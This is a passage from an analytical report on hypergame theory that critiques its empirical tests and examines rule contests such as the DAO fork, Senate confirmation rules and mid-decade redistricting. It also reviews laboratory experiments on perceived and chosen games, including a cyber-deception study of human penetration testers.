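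Trencsenyi's other test shows how little a successful fit can mean. This was the search that found 16 hypergames to explain mutual cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma. Trencsenyi does not report the same count for the other outcomes, but it is easy to do by hand. Each player can hold any of the four attitudes and attribute any of the four to the other, which gives 16 possible perceived games per player and 256 hypergames in all. These are the numbers in which each outcome is an equilibrium of both perceived games:

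| Outcome | Hypergames that justify it |
|---|---|
| **Both cooperate** | 16 |
| **Both defect** | 81 |
| **Only player 1 cooperates** | 4 |
| **Only player 2 cooperates** | 4 |

The program would have found beliefs that made the two players' actions rational whatever they had done, so finding such beliefs for cooperation is no evidence for the theory. The weaker definition of equilibrium, which Trencsenyi needed for the fall of France, is even more permissive because it lets the analyst explain each side separately.

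Mutual defection has about five times as many explanations as mutual cooperation, and 20 times as many as either one-sided outcome. These ratios would roughly predict how often each outcome occurs if all 256 hypergames were equally likely, but there is no reason to think they are. A prediction would require measuring how common each attitude is. Harsanyi's theory requires the same kind of information, which hypergame theorists had hoped to do without.

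### What a fair test would require

An analyst could avoid most of these problems by writing the model down before knowing the result. The record would have to include each side's options and rankings, the test of stability, and the outcomes that would count as failures. The shipping trial came closest to this. It would also help if someone else judged whether the prediction was right.

The prediction also has to be narrow enough that it could be wrong. Fraser and Hipel's model of a dispute over a water project in North Dakota has 23 feasible outcomes, seven of which are equilibria. Someone who picked seven outcomes at random would include the right one about 30% of the time. The wartime and Cuban models do better as a group. The Normandy model predicts one of nine outcomes, the Cuban game two of 12, and Fraser and Hipel's version of 1940 two of six. Random choices of the same size would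 get all three right only once in 162 attempts. That would be an impressive record if the analysts had fixed these models in advance, although any well-informed observer should beat random choice.

A more demanding comparison would give three groups of people the same information. The first would build hypergames, the second would build a single game that all the players are assumed to share, and the third would make forecasts without a formal model. If the first group did better than the third but no better than the second, the benefit would come from game theory in general rather than from modelling different perceptions. The Cuban case suggests this could easily happen.

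Past conflicts could still be useful if the analysts did not know how they ended. One team could prepare files from documents written before the decisive choice and disguise the names and places. A second team would then work out what each side believed and predict what it would do. The disguise would fail for the fall of France, but it might work for an obscure trade dispute or a minor border incident.

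Hypergame analysts have mostly studied famous surprises, in which one side's perceived game was badly wrong. Governments must also have overlooked many moves that no opponent made, and those oversights left no defeat to explain. Someone who looks only at the defeats cannot tell how often a missing option leads to one. A researcher could instead take every crisis of a certain kind over a fixed period, use documents written beforehand to identify the gaps in each side's perceived game, and check whether the sides with larger gaps were surprised more often.

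## Documented contests over rules

Unlike wartime commanders, people who fight over rules mostly act in public, because they need others to vote for a change, adopt it or obey it. So they leave a good record of their moves and stated reasons, though those reasons may not be the real ones.

### The DAO and the Ethereum split

Ethereum is a network of computers that jointly keep a ledger, or blockchain, of who owns its currency, ether. The ledger also holds programs called smart contracts, which receive and pay out ether automatically. The DAO was a smart contract that worked as an investment fund without managers. *Blockchain-based Venture Capital Fund Hacked for $60 Million* (Morris, 2016) reports that the fund raised more than $150 million in May 2016.

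An investor who wanted to leave could "split" from the fund and take a share of its ether into a new "child DAO". On 17 June 2016 somebody called the split function again from inside a split, and collected the same share many times. The attacker took more than $60 million, about a third of the fund.

The next day, an anonymous writer who claimed to be the attacker published an open letter, saying they had "rightfully claimed 3,641,694 ether" by using a feature of the code and calling any attempt to take it back a seizure. Ethereum's creator, Vitalik Buterin (2016), defined theft from a smart contract in *Thinking About Smart Contract Security* as a difference "between implementation and intent". By that definition the attacker was a thief, since nobody had meant the fund to pay a departing investor many times. But Buterin conceded that people cannot fully express what they intend.

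The fund's terms partly favoured the attacker. According to its website, "The DAO's code controls" wherever the code conflicts with a description of it. But Bitcoin Magazine's *A Legal Analysis of the DAO Exploit and Possible Investor Rights* shows that this settled little. The terms gave two different locations for the authoritative code, and they covered the creation of the fund's tokens more clearly than the fund's operation. A file published with the code also stated that the word "contract" did not mean a legally binding contract.

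Nobody could edit The DAO's code or cancel a transaction, but people could switch to software that kept the ledger by different rules, which is called a fork. A soft fork makes the rules stricter, for instance by refusing certain transactions. A hard fork allows something that the old software would reject, so anyone who doesn't switch ends up with a different ledger.

The attacker could not withdraw the ether from the child DAO for about 27 days, which gave others time to respond. On the day of the attack, Buterin, in *CRITICAL UPDATE Re* (2016), announced a proposed soft fork that would freeze the ether without reversing anything. Hacking Distributed's *Thoughts on The DAO Hack* (2016) warned that rolling back the ledger would "send a terrible message", because a smart contract that people can undo is hardly better than a paper one. A week later, Szilágyi, in *DAO Wars* (2016), left the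 decision on the freeze to Ethereum's users and noted that some doubted there was anything to fix. Meanwhile, a group of friendly hackers called Robin Hood tried to steal the money back and partly succeeded (Fortune, 2016).

The freeze never took effect, and in July the developers prepared a hard fork instead. It would move all the fund's ether to a new contract, from which investors could withdraw 1 ether for every 100 of their tokens. In *To fork or not to fork*, Wilcke (2016) wrote that neither the Ethereum Foundation, which supports the network's development, nor any other single entity could decide whether to fork. The developers still had to choose their program's default for users who expressed no preference, and they let an online vote, weighted by each voter's ether holdings, decide it. According to *Initial Crypto-asset Offerings (ICOs), tokenization and corporate governance* (2019),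 87% of the vote favoured the fork.

The fork took place on 20 July and moved about 12 million ether. Buterin's *Hard Fork Completed* (2016) records that roughly 85% of miners, who add new entries to the ledger, adopted it. Some users kept the old ledger going under the name Ethereum Classic. This community wrote in its declaration of independence that "Code is law". It also complained that the developers had called the vote unofficial, then contradicted this the day before deciding to fork.

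As Buterin explained in *Onward from the Hard Fork* (2016), anyone who had held ether before the fork now held it on both ledgers. The fund's investors could get their money back on the new ledger, while the attacker kept the disputed ether on the old one.

Users choosing between the ledgers faced a coordination game, since a currency is more useful when more people use it. Suppose a ledger is worth 10 times the share of people who use it, and a dissenter values the old rules at an extra 2. If 85% of people switch, the dissenter gets 8.5 from the new ledger and 3.5 from the old one, and so should switch too. The default setting therefore mattered, because users with no opinion would keep it and others would follow them. In this simple model, the old ledger dies out. It survived, perhaps partly because dissenters owned ether on both ledgers and did not have to choose.

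Ethereum's users may have become less willing to intervene since then. In a poll three years later about reversing an imaginary hack, 63% of almost 14,600 respondents said intervention is never acceptable, according to The Defiant's *Ethereans Reject DAO-Style Hard Fork*. But unlike the investors of 2016, the respondents had no money at stake.

### Confirmation votes in the US Senate

The US Senate confirms the judges and senior officials whom the president nominates. Before 2013, ending debate on a nominee took 60 of its 100 votes, so 41 senators could block a nominee. Ending debate on a change to the Senate's written rules takes two thirds of those voting. But a simple majority can overrule the presiding officer's interpretation of a rule, and the new interpretation becomes a precedent. Senators call this the "nuclear option".

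In November 2013, Senate Republicans were blocking President Obama's nominees to an important appeals court. Democrats, who controlled the Senate, used the nuclear option to let a simple majority end debate on every nomination except those to the Supreme Court. The Republican leader, Mitch McConnell, warned them that they would regret it. Republicans won the Senate a year later. In April 2017, with a Republican president in office, they removed the Supreme Court exception when Democrats blocked Neil Gorsuch's nomination.

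By 2025 a united majority could confirm any nominee, but each contested one still took floor time. The Senate had usually approved minor nominees in groups without a recorded vote, as long as no senator objected. Democrats now objected. Axios' *Senate GOP invokes "nuclear option" to confirm batches of Trump nominees* (2025) puts the resulting backlog in September at more than 140 civilian nominees.

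The Republican leader, John Thune, put forward 48 nominees as a single group. He argued that the 2013 precedent allowed a simple majority to end debate on taking them up together. The presiding officer ruled against him. Republicans wanted this ruling so that they could overturn it, which PBS's *How Republicans are trying to change Senate rules* compares to setting up bowling pins to knock them down. The Senate overturned the ruling by 53 votes to 45, according to the roll calls in LegiPlex.

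A Senate majority can now agree to consider a group of nominees and confirm them in one vote. The change does not cover judges or cabinet members. The Senate Republican Leader (2025) reported that the Senate confirmed the 48 nominees a week later. It confirmed another 107 in one night in October, according to Legis1, although a large group can still need four procedural votes spread over ten days or more.

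Both parties knew that a majority could do this but disagreed about whether it should. One Republican senator argued in the Congressional Record (2025) that Democrats had already used the real nuclear option by "filibustering everything", and that Republicans were adapting a proposal from Democratic colleagues. Democrats answered that Trump's nominees were unusually poor and needed individual scrutiny.

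A majority that changes the rule gains now, but the other party will later use the new rule against it. Restraint avoids that loss only if the other party would also have left the rule alone. Suppose the majority gains 1 today from the change and will lose 2 later, after discounting. If the other party would make the change anyway with probability q, restraint saves only 2(1 − q) on average, so the majority should change the rule whenever q is above one half. Each change also gives both parties a reason to raise their estimate of q. After 2013, for instance, Republicans had little reason to think Democrats would preserve the 60-vote requirement for Supreme Court nominees if it blocked a Democratic nominee.

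The 2025 change may not hurt Republicans for some time. ABC News' *Who won the redistricting war?* (2026) projected that Democrats would take control of the Senate in the November election, but Trump remains president until January 2029. A Democratic majority can decline to take up his nominees. It will benefit from confirming nominees in groups mainly under a Democratic president.

### Mid-decade redistricting

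US states redraw their districts for the House of Representatives after the census every ten years. Federal law does not stop them from redrawing them at other times. In many states the legislature draws the map, so the party in control can arrange the districts to win more seats, a practice called gerrymandering. Most states had nevertheless waited for the census, and Michigan Public (2025) describes the recent race to redraw as the first of its kind since the 1960s.

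The redistricting contest began in summer 2025, when President Trump called on Texas to redraw its electoral map to tilt five more seats towards Republicans. He wanted to prevent losses in the 2026 midterm elections, according to PBS's *Republicans won the redistricting battle*. Democratic legislators walked out for over two weeks to delay the map, which they said diluted the voting power of Black and Latino communities, but Texas adopted it. California's Democrats responded with a map that could flip five Republican seats, and the state's voters approved it in a special election.

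A lower court found that the Texas map probably discriminated against minority voters. McDowell News' *MAP EFFORTS MARCH ON* reports that the US Supreme Court voted six to three in December to let Texas use it. In April 2026, Virginia's voters narrowly approved a map that might have given Democrats four more seats. Brookings' *Will Virginia be the final mid-decade redistricting battle* then estimated that the new maps nationwide could give Republicans as many as nine more seats and Democrats as many as ten.

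Two court rulings soon upset this balance. In *Louisiana v. Callais*, the US Supreme Court weakened the Voting Rights Act, and several states used the decision to eliminate majority-Black districts that leaned Democratic. Virginia's supreme court then threw out the state's new map, finding that legislators had violated the state constitution when they put the proposal on the ballot (PBS, *A state-by-state guide to the redistricting fight*). By June, Republicans hoped for up to 16 extra seats and Democrats for six. According to Axios' *How Republicans made the House harder for Democrats to win* (2026), the new maps were worth nearly 2 percentage points to Republicans nationally.

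In November, Democrats won at least 257 of the 435 seats. In *Why Republican redistricting flopped*, Cameron (2026) looked at nine redrawn districts that forecasters had rated toss-ups or better for Democrats, and found that Republicans lost all nine. Many commentators concluded that the redrawing had backfired.

A gerrymander can backfire because a party that tries to win more districts has to spread its voters more thinly. Imagine a state with five equal districts where Republicans have 55% of the vote:

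| | Republican share in district 1 | Republican share in each other district | Republican seats | Republican seats after a six-point drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Cautious map** | 15% | 65% | 4 | 4 |
| **Greedy map** | 55% | 55% | 5 | 0 |

Something a little like this may have happened in Texas. Stanton reports in *Four States May Redraw Their Congressional Maps After Midterm Blue Tsunami* that Republicans gained just one redrawn seat there, near Dallas, and lost two of their own in South Texas.

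The new maps still helped Republicans, though by much less than they had hoped and nowhere near enough to keep the House. Rakich (2026), in *Mid-decade redistricting was supposed to help Republicans. Did it actually backfire?*, compared the results with what the 2024 maps would probably have produced and found that the new maps saved Republicans several seats, including in Texas and Florida. A New York Times analysis quoted in Political Wire's *Redistricting Wars Didn’t Really Backfire on Republicans* (2026) found that redistricting backfired only in North Carolina, and "only barely" there.

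The contest continues. ABC News' *After mid-decade redistricting backfires for Republicans, Democrats split on redrawing congressional maps* (2026) reports that Hakeem Jeffries, the incoming Democratic speaker, wants to ban both partisan gerrymandering and mid-decade redrawing within a year, but also said that Democrats would not "unilaterally disarm" if Republicans carried on. Trump could veto a ban. The Democratic governors of New Jersey and Pennsylvania have said they don't plan to redraw, but Wisconsin's governor-elect would sign a new map, and Maryland's voters have made it legally easier to redraw theirs. Republican-controlled Mississippi may also redraw before 2028.

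Jeffries's language suggests the arms race described at the start of this report, in which the threat of retaliation can sustain mutual restraint. That was a reasonable description in April 2026, when each party expected to gain about as much as it lost. By June, the courts had changed the payoffs during the contest, and Republicans expected to come out as many as ten seats ahead. A party that expects a net gain like this prefers a full-scale redistricting war to mutual restraint, so the other side's threat to join in will not deter it.

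### Disputed rules and disputed changes

In the Senate, both parties agreed on what the existing rule was and who could change it. In redistricting, the parties argued in court over what the law allowed in Texas, Louisiana and Virginia, but they accepted that the courts would decide. Ethereum's users disagreed about what the rules were and had no judge whom both sides recognised.

| | Who could change the rule | Who settled disputes about it | Could the losers keep the old rule? |
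|---|---|---|---|
| **The DAO** | Anyone, by choosing which software to run | Nobody | Yes, on the old ledger |
| **Senate** | A majority of senators | The same majority | No |
| **Redistricting** | State legislatures, sometimes with voters | Courts | No |

Reijers, Wuisman and Mannan (2018) ask how far The DAO attack and its aftermath were a "state of exception", the jurist Carl Schmitt's term for a crisis in which someone suspends the ordinary legal order. The comparison is useful because Ethereum's code contained no procedure for deciding whether to override it. But Ethereum's majority could not impose its decision on everyone, as Schmitt's sovereign can, because dissenters could carry on without the majority.

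A repeated game with rule changes added as moves explains the Senate well. Everyone could foresee the nuclear option, and the main uncertainty was how the other party would behave later. The same kind of model can explain redistricting if it includes chance moves for court rulings and the national vote. Republicans who drew ambitious maps may have underestimated how badly the election would go, but that would be an ordinary misjudgement of odds in a game both parties understood.

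Differences in how the parties perceived the game still help explain the Senate case. A strategy of cooperating until the other side breaks the arrangement works only if both sides agree on what counts as a breach. Republicans thought Democrats had broken the arrangement by refusing consent to every nominee, and Democrats could think the same of Republicans for changing the procedure. Each party could see its own move as justified punishment and the other's as new aggression.

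The DAO is the strongest candidate for a hypergame, particularly before the attack. Most investors probably would not have put money into a fund they thought one participant could drain. But according to Bitcoin Magazine, several well-known programmers had discussed the flaw before anyone exploited it.

The attacker may also have overlooked a move. Someone who believed the code contained all the rules would have left a fork out of their model of the game. However, the open letter appeared after Buterin announced the proposed freeze, so it is poor evidence of what the attacker expected beforehand. An attacker who thought a fork possible but unlikely might have acted the same way.

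Both sides also had money at stake and may have endorsed whichever rules favoured them. A researcher could test this by comparing the votes of ether holders who had invested in The DAO with those of holders who had not. If both groups voted alike, that would weaken the self-interest explanation and strengthen the explanation that the two sides really disagreed about the rules.

In each of these three famous contests, somebody changed a rule. They show that such contests occur and how they can unfold but, like the famous surprises that hypergame analysts study, they don't show how common such cases are. Redistricting allows a rough count, because there is a record for every state, whether or not it acted. Of the 44 states with more than one House district, Cameron lists nine that had new maps for 2026, and two of those, Ohio and Utah, were acting on legal requirements. Even in the busiest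 such episode for decades, most states that could have redrawn their maps left them alone.

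## Laboratory experiments on perceived games and chosen rules

In a laboratory, an experimenter can give many people the same game and change one feature for half of them, whereas nobody can rerun the Ethereum split with a different default setting. The experimenter also knows the true game, and so can tell who has misread it without searching archives for evidence of their beliefs.

### Games that people simplify

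Most experimenters show subjects a payoff table and assume that they understand it. Devetag and Warglien (2008) tested this assumption in *Playing the wrong game* by having subjects build their own representation of a game and then play by it. They could then compare each subject's perceived game with the real one.

Devetag and Warglien suspected that people simplify a game when they find it hard to keep both players' rankings in mind. If the two rankings are identical or exactly opposed, anyone who knows one knows the other. In a prisoner's dilemma or chicken, the players agree about some pairs of outcomes and disagree about others, so each has to remember both rankings. They found that subjects had more trouble representing games in which the rankings were related in complicated ways, and that subjects with a smaller short-term memory seemed to have more difficulty. Most of the subjects'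 mistaken versions of a game were simpler than the true one, and the subjects then made choices that fitted those versions.

That last finding supports Bennett's idea that a move can look irrational and still make sense in the game the player sees. Bennett's commanders lacked information or imagination, but these subjects had the information and lost track of part of it while thinking. Such misperception could occur even between players who hide nothing from each other.

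Misperception of the game also makes other experiments harder to interpret. A subject who departs from equilibrium may be reasoning badly, or may be reasoning soundly about a different game from the one the experimenter intended. Some subjects fail to recognise a game when an experimenter presents it abstractly, but choose the dominant action when the same game appears in a familiar setting.

### One game with two names

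In *The name of the game*, Liberman, Samuels and Ross (2004) kept the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma the same and changed only its name. Stanford undergraduates played several rounds of it as either the "Wall Street Game" or the "Community Game". Israeli fighter pilots played it in Hebrew, under names that suggested a stock market or a community. In the first round, about two thirds of the Stanford students cooperated in the Community Game, and about one third in the Wall Street Game.

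People who knew the players had predicted who would cooperate, but their predictions did not distinguish cooperators from defectors. They also expected the game's name to matter much less than it did.

Standard theory predicts that players who care only about their own payoffs and know which round is the last will defect throughout, whatever the experimenter calls the game. The name might change what players want or what they expect their partner to do. In 2012, Tore Ellingsen and colleagues found a way to distinguish between these explanations. They also got more cooperation under a community name than under a stock market name when both players chose at once. The difference disappeared when the players moved in turn, and when only one of them had a choice. If the name had changed what players wanted, they should have cooperated more under the community name in those cases too.

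The name therefore seems to affect play mainly by changing what players expect of each other. Many people like to cooperate if their partner does, but they need some reason to expect that, and a name that both have heard can provide one.

Both players in a pair heard the same name for the game, so this was not a hypergame. Researchers could easily make it one by giving partners different names and letting each assume that both had heard the same name. Half of the pairs might then start with one player cooperating and the other defecting, and researchers could use later rounds to infer how each player explained the mismatch. The same method would work with the earlier prisoner's dilemma and chicken tables. Experimental economists generally refuse to lie to their subjects, but here they would only have to withhold the partner's table.

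### Decoys and warnings

Some researchers in computer security do mislead their subjects, because deception is what they study. *The Tularosa Study*, by Ferguson-Walter, Shade and colleagues, describes an experiment with more than 130 professional "red teamers", whom organisations hire to break into their networks to find weak points. Each tester attacked a separate copy of a simulated company network with 50 real machines. For about half of the testers, the network also contained 50 decoys that responded to a scan almost exactly as real machines would, but that nobody could break into. The experimenters also told about half of the testers, some with decoys and some without, that there might be deception on the network.

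Ferguson-Walter, Major and colleagues (2021), in *Examining the Efficacy of Decoy-based and Psychological Cyber Deception*, analysed the results for 123 testers in four groups:

| | Not warned | Warned |
|---|---|---|
| **No decoys** | Sees the network correctly (35 testers) | Suspects a deception that does not exist (28) |
| **Decoys** | Takes decoys for real machines and suspects nothing (30) | Sees the same false network but knows that something may be wrong (30) |

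The two groups with decoys faced the same network. The unwarned testers acted on their own picture of it and had no reason to think that the defender's was different, like players in a first-level hypergame. The warned testers knew that the two pictures might differ, as at least one player does in a second-level hypergame. Testers were assigned to the groups more or less at random, so any difference between these two groups should come from the warning. Ferguson-Walter, Fugate and colleagues had already modelled such conflicts as hypergames in *Game Theory for Adaptive Defensive Cyber Deception* (2018), and had drawn the same distinction between a "naive" attacker and a "sophisticated" one who knows that deception may be part of the game.

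The match with the two levels holds only from the attacker's side. *Single-Leader-Multiple-Followers Stackelberg Security Game with Hypergame Framework* (2021) uses the second level for a case where the followers are misinformed and only the leader knows it. By that standard, a defender who plants decoys is in a second-level hypergame whether or not the attacker was warned. But nobody played the defender in the Tularosa study, and the decoys did not adapt to the testers' actions, so only the testers' view of the game varied.

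The decoys slowed the testers down. These are averages per tester for two of the measures. EternalBlue is a well-known attack on Windows, and the experimenters had left several machines vulnerable to it.

| | No decoys, not warned | No decoys, warned | Decoys, not warned | Decoys, warned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Detected EternalBlue attempts on real machines** | 3.9 | 3.8 | 2.9 | 0.9 |
| **Successful exploits the tester reported** | 8.4 | 4.8 | 2.3 | 1.9 |

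On the networks with decoys, 52% of the commands that contained a machine's address contained a decoy's address. Every tester on those networks set off a decoy alarm before reporting a successful break-in to a real machine. Thirteen testers copied valuable files from networks without decoys and six did so from networks with them, but the difference just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

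The warned testers did no better than the unwarned ones, and by some measures they did worse. This result is more surprising, because in the earlier example a player who discovered how the other saw the game could avoid a clash. The warned testers set off their first decoy alarm after about 12 minutes on average, against 21 for the unwarned testers, apparently because some of them went looking for the deception. Only one tester correctly identified any decoys, and that tester also mistook several real machines for fakes, writing that "Every machine I came across seemed like it could be a honeypot", a security term for a trap.

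The difference probably comes from what each player learned. The player in the example learned the other's whole payoff table. The testers learned only that there might be something they did not know, and they had little idea what it was. Halpern and Rêgo represent this situation with a "virtual move". In an earlier pilot study, the researchers told testers specifically to expect decoys, and those testers began more slowly.

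The evidence about the warning is weaker than the evidence about the decoys. Ferguson-Walter and colleagues concede that the early alarms could also mean the warning made the decoys less effective at delaying people. Only 11 warned testers tried to log in to a decoy, compared with 22 unwarned ones. The researchers count this as a sign of slower progress, but testers who had grown wary of decoys would do the same. They ran many comparisons and left most of the non-significant ones out of the paper, so a few of the reported differences may be due to chance.

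The warning had no statistically significant effect on performance where there were no decoys. Some testers nevertheless blamed their failures on it. One of them wrote that the network "was filled with deception" and had wasted most of the day. The researchers suspect that their simulated network had too few of the ordinary faults that a suspicious person could mistake for a trap. The testers also had only one day for a job that over half of them said normally takes a week or more, and they faced no penalty if they were caught.

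On a second day, the experimenters removed the decoys from the networks that had them and did not repeat the warnings. Comparing the two days could show whether suspicion persists after its cause is gone, as some misperceptions do in Sasaki and Kijima's theory. The 2021 results do not include this comparison.

Two newer experiments deal with related kinds of ignorance. In *Position Uncertainty in a Prisoner's Dilemma Game* (2025), 85 subjects at Lancaster played a prisoner's dilemma in sequence without knowing their own place in the order. They were all aware of this uncertainty, so they shared one game of the kind Harsanyi's theory handles. *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games* (2025) reports on 72 students who played a game in which each player picks a number from 0 to 100 and whoever comes closest to a set fraction of the average wins. In the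 only equilibrium, everyone picks zero. Students picked lower numbers against language models than against people because they expected the models to be more rational and, oddly, more cooperative. Only their beliefs about their opponents differed, since the rules were the same against both kinds of opponent.

### Moving to a group that punishes

In other experiments, people choose the rules they will play under. In 2006, Gürerk, Irlenbusch and Rockenbach let 84 people choose between a community whose members could punish and reward one another and one whose members could not. The subjects played in seven groups of 12 for 30 rounds and could change community before every round.

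After choosing a community, each person received 20 tokens and decided how many to put into a common pot. The experimenters multiplied the pot by 1.6 and divided it equally among the members of that community. Someone who contributed c tokens, in a community of n people who contributed C in total, therefore ended this stage with

20 − c + 1.6C/n.

If all 12 join the same community and contribute everything, each gets 32 tokens instead of 20. But each token returns only 1.6/12, or about 0.13, to its contributor, so each person does better by keeping their own. Everybody then received another 20 tokens, which members of the community with sanctions could spend on punishing or rewarding each other. Each token spent on punishment took three from its target, and each token spent on reward gave its target one.

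Suppose the players care only about their own tokens and know when the game ends. Nobody will then pay to punish in the last round, so nobody has a reason to contribute in it. The same reasoning applies to each earlier round. Everyone should earn 40 tokens a round in either community and have no reason to prefer one to the other.

The subjects behaved quite differently. Only 37% chose the community with sanctions in the first round, but 93% were in it by the last, where they contributed an average of 19.3 of their 20 tokens. They earned 51.4 tokens in that round, compared with 41.9 for the few people in the other community. In the first round, however, members of the community with sanctions earned about five tokens less than people in the other community, and it took about five rounds for their community to become the more profitable one.

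Lo Iacono, Przepiorka and colleagues (2023), in *The competitive advantage of sanctioning institutions revisited*, repeated the experiment exactly, with 144 people in each of seven European laboratories. Their criteria, set in advance, were that in the last round a majority chose the community with sanctions in significantly more than half of the groups, at least 75% of people chose it overall, and its members contributed and earned significantly more than the others. Five laboratories met every criterion. In Oxford, only 64% of people chose sanctions, and they earned barely more than the rest. In Warsaw, 83% chose sanctions, but their advantage in earnings was not statistically significant.

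One part of the original result did not replicate. Gürerk and colleagues had emphasised that their subjects were initially averse to sanctions, but more than half of the subjects in each of the seven new laboratories chose sanctions in the first round. The original sample may just have been unusual.

Still, few findings about chosen rules have passed such a demanding test. The replication doesn't show whether the result holds outside Europe, because the pandemic forced Lo Iacono and colleagues to drop laboratories in New York, Santiago and Abu Dhabi. The replication also kept the original prices, and sanctions might lose their appeal if punishment cost more. The comparison of earnings in the last round is also rather lopsided. In Zurich, for example, only five of the 144 people remained in the community without sanctions.

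These subjects chose a rule by moving, so nobody had to live under a rule they had rejected. Their situation was closer to that of Ethereum users, who could keep the old ledger if they dissented, than to that of senators. The punishers also worked unpaid, and in most laboratories only about a fifth to a quarter of the high contributors punished anyone who contributed little. This may not work with enforcers who need funding. In other experiments, subjects could pay into a shared punishment fund, but the fund became established only if it also punished people who contributed to the common project but not to the fund, which is a small version of Hurwicz's question about who guards the guardians.

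### Voting for a fine

If a group adopts a rule, such as a fine, and then cooperates, the rule may have caused the cooperation, or the group may have adopted it because its members were already cooperative. *Institutions and Behavior* (Dal Bó, Foster and Putterman, 2010) separated these possibilities with an experiment on 276 students at Brown University.

The students played in groups of four and met a randomly chosen member of their group in each round. They began with ten rounds of a prisoner's dilemma. Each group then voted on whether to fine anyone who defected against a cooperator. These are a player's points, with and without the fine:

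| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 50 | 10 |
| **Defect, no fine** | 60 | 40 |
| **Defect, with the fine** | 48 | 40 |

After the vote, the computer randomly counted or ignored each group's votes. If it ignored them, it chose at random whether to impose the fine. The students learned which of these had happened, but not how many people had voted each way. The researchers could then compare students who had cast the same vote and faced the same payoffs, but differed in whether their group had chosen the fine.

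Cooperation had fallen from 32% in the first round to 7% in the tenth. These are the rates in the next round, for students who now faced the fine:

| | Group chose the fine | Computer imposed the fine |
|---|---|---|
| **Voted for it** | 82% | 58% |
| **Voted against it** | 41% | 42% |

Cooperation was about 55 percentage points higher in groups that had voted to adopt the fine than in groups that had voted to reject it. Dal Bó and colleagues attribute 36 points of this difference to the fine itself, 14 to the group's having chosen it, and only 4 to differences between the people in the two types of group.

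With the fine, mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both equilibria, but the students' behaviour matched neither. Cooperating earns more than defecting only if the partner cooperates with a probability above 30/32, or about 94%. In groups that had chosen the fine, 72% of students cooperated in that round. Against such partners, a cooperator earns about 39 points on average and a defector about 46, so the students who cooperated would, on average, have earned more in that round by defecting.

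The vote was also close, with 53% for the fine and 47% against. Voting against it can make sense, since a student who expected everyone to defect anyway had nothing to gain from the fine, and one who hoped to exploit a cooperator would rather get 60 than 48. But nearly half of the students rejected a rule that raised cooperation substantially even when a computer imposed it. That is a reason for caution about models such as Barbera and Jackson's, in which voters correctly foresee how often each rule will benefit them. Students who voted for the fine tended to have higher mathematics scores.

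The vote may have mattered because it revealed something about the other players. A student who learns that the group chose the fine can infer that at least two of the four members voted for it. In 2009, Dal Bó and colleagues ran more sessions with 148 new students and gave some of them this information even though the computer had imposed the fine. Among those who had voted for the fine, 62.5% cooperated, which is much closer to the earlier 58% than to the earlier 82%. The researchers conclude that information explains only about a fifth of the effect. This evidence is weaker than their main comparison because it compares students from 2009 with students from 2006, and students were not randomly assigned to the two years.

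Their results also differed by mathematics score. Among students who had voted for the fine and scored in the lower half, 86% cooperated when the group had chosen it and 38% when the computer had. In the upper half, the figures were 77% and 76%. Dal Bó and colleagues take this as further evidence against the information explanation, since stronger students should be better at working out what a vote reveals. But the groups were small, and this result needs its own replication.

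*The Democracy Effect* reanalysed the 2010 data with a different method and confirmed that the vote had an effect. It found no such effect in a new experiment, in which subjects did a real task and their pay did not depend on anyone else's effort. This suggests a vote matters because people need to coordinate. A group's decision may give everyone the same reason to expect cooperation, as the name "Community Game" did.

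### Choosing from the experimenter's menu

In both experiments on rules, the researchers set all the options. Gürerk and colleagues' subjects could not create a third community that allowed rewards but no punishments. The Brown students could not propose a larger fine, trade votes or challenge the computer when it overruled them. The experiments therefore test how people choose between given rules and behave afterwards. They cannot show how people come up with a new rule, as the losing side did in Philadelphia in 1787, or how they act when they disagree about which rule is in force.

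The Tularosa testers had far more freedom. They had over 600 security tools, could write their own, and decided what was worth finding, so they could have made moves the experimenters hadn't planned for. That freedom made the results much harder to score. Because the testers had no fixed target, the researchers had to piece together each tester's progress from keystrokes, network traffic, written reports and text extracted from screen recordings. An experimenter who let subjects invent their own rules would face a similar problem, because different groups could end up playing different games.

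## Simulations and language-model players

Unlike the Tularosa researchers, someone who simulates a conflict on a computer decides what every player believes. For a 2025 survey of such work, Trencsenyi and colleagues searched Google Scholar for "hypergame theory" and got 320 results. After they removed duplicates, papers in other languages, other surveys and papers that barely used the idea, 113 remained. In 69, only an outside analyst used the hypergame. The other 44 gave artificial agents a hypergame to reason with, or showed how to do so.

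Half of the 44 papers are purely theoretical, with an algorithm or a worked case but no running program. The survey classes 11 of the rest as experimental and 11 as practical, although "practical" here means tested in realistic simulations or settings modelled on real life. Cybersecurity is the most active field, which makes sense because defenders already try to mislead intruders. The literature is still small, and two pairs of authors account for nearly a third of the papers. One of those pairs is Gharesifard and Cortés, who proposed swap learning.

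### Weighing several guesses about an opponent

Nine of the 44 papers, all on cybersecurity, use the "hypergame normal form", the kind of model Russell Vane built of the fall of France. It represents the game from one player's point of view and assigns a weight to each of that player's guesses about how the opponent will choose.

The survey illustrates it with rock-paper-scissors. The player thinks it most likely that the opponent cannot play scissors, but also considers that the opponent may play as people do online or may play the equilibrium. The bottom row is the weighted average of the three guesses.

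| Guess about the opponent | Weight | Rock | Paper | Scissors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Cannot play scissors** | 0.50 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0 |
| **Plays as people do online** | 0.25 | 0.326 | 0.346 | 0.328 |
| **Plays the equilibrium** | 0.25 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| **Combined belief** | | 0.415 | 0.420 | 0.165 |

A win scores 1, a draw 0 and a loss −1. Against the combined belief, paper scores an average of 0.415 − 0.165, or about 0.25. Scissors averages almost 0 and rock about −0.25, so a player who trusts these guesses should choose paper.

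The opponent may have foreseen this and be ready with scissors. Vane allows for that with g, the fear of being outguessed, as in the earlier calculation for Gamelin. Written another way, that calculation gives a plan's "hypergame expected utility":

(1 − g) × (expected payoff under the player's beliefs) + g × (worst-case payoff).

For paper this gives 0.25(1 − g) − g, which falls below zero once g exceeds about 0.20. Beyond that point, choosing at random with equal chances is better than paper, because it averages zero whatever the opponent does.

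The table also has a weakness in assuming that an opponent without scissors picks rock and paper equally often. A sensible opponent who doesn't recognise scissors would always choose paper, as in the earlier example. Using that assumption in the first row raises the combined chance of paper to about 0.67. The best reply is then scissors, which earns about 0.50, while paper earns nothing. The advice changes even though the player's guess about what the opponent perceives stays the same, because it also depends on how the player expects the opponent to act on that perception.

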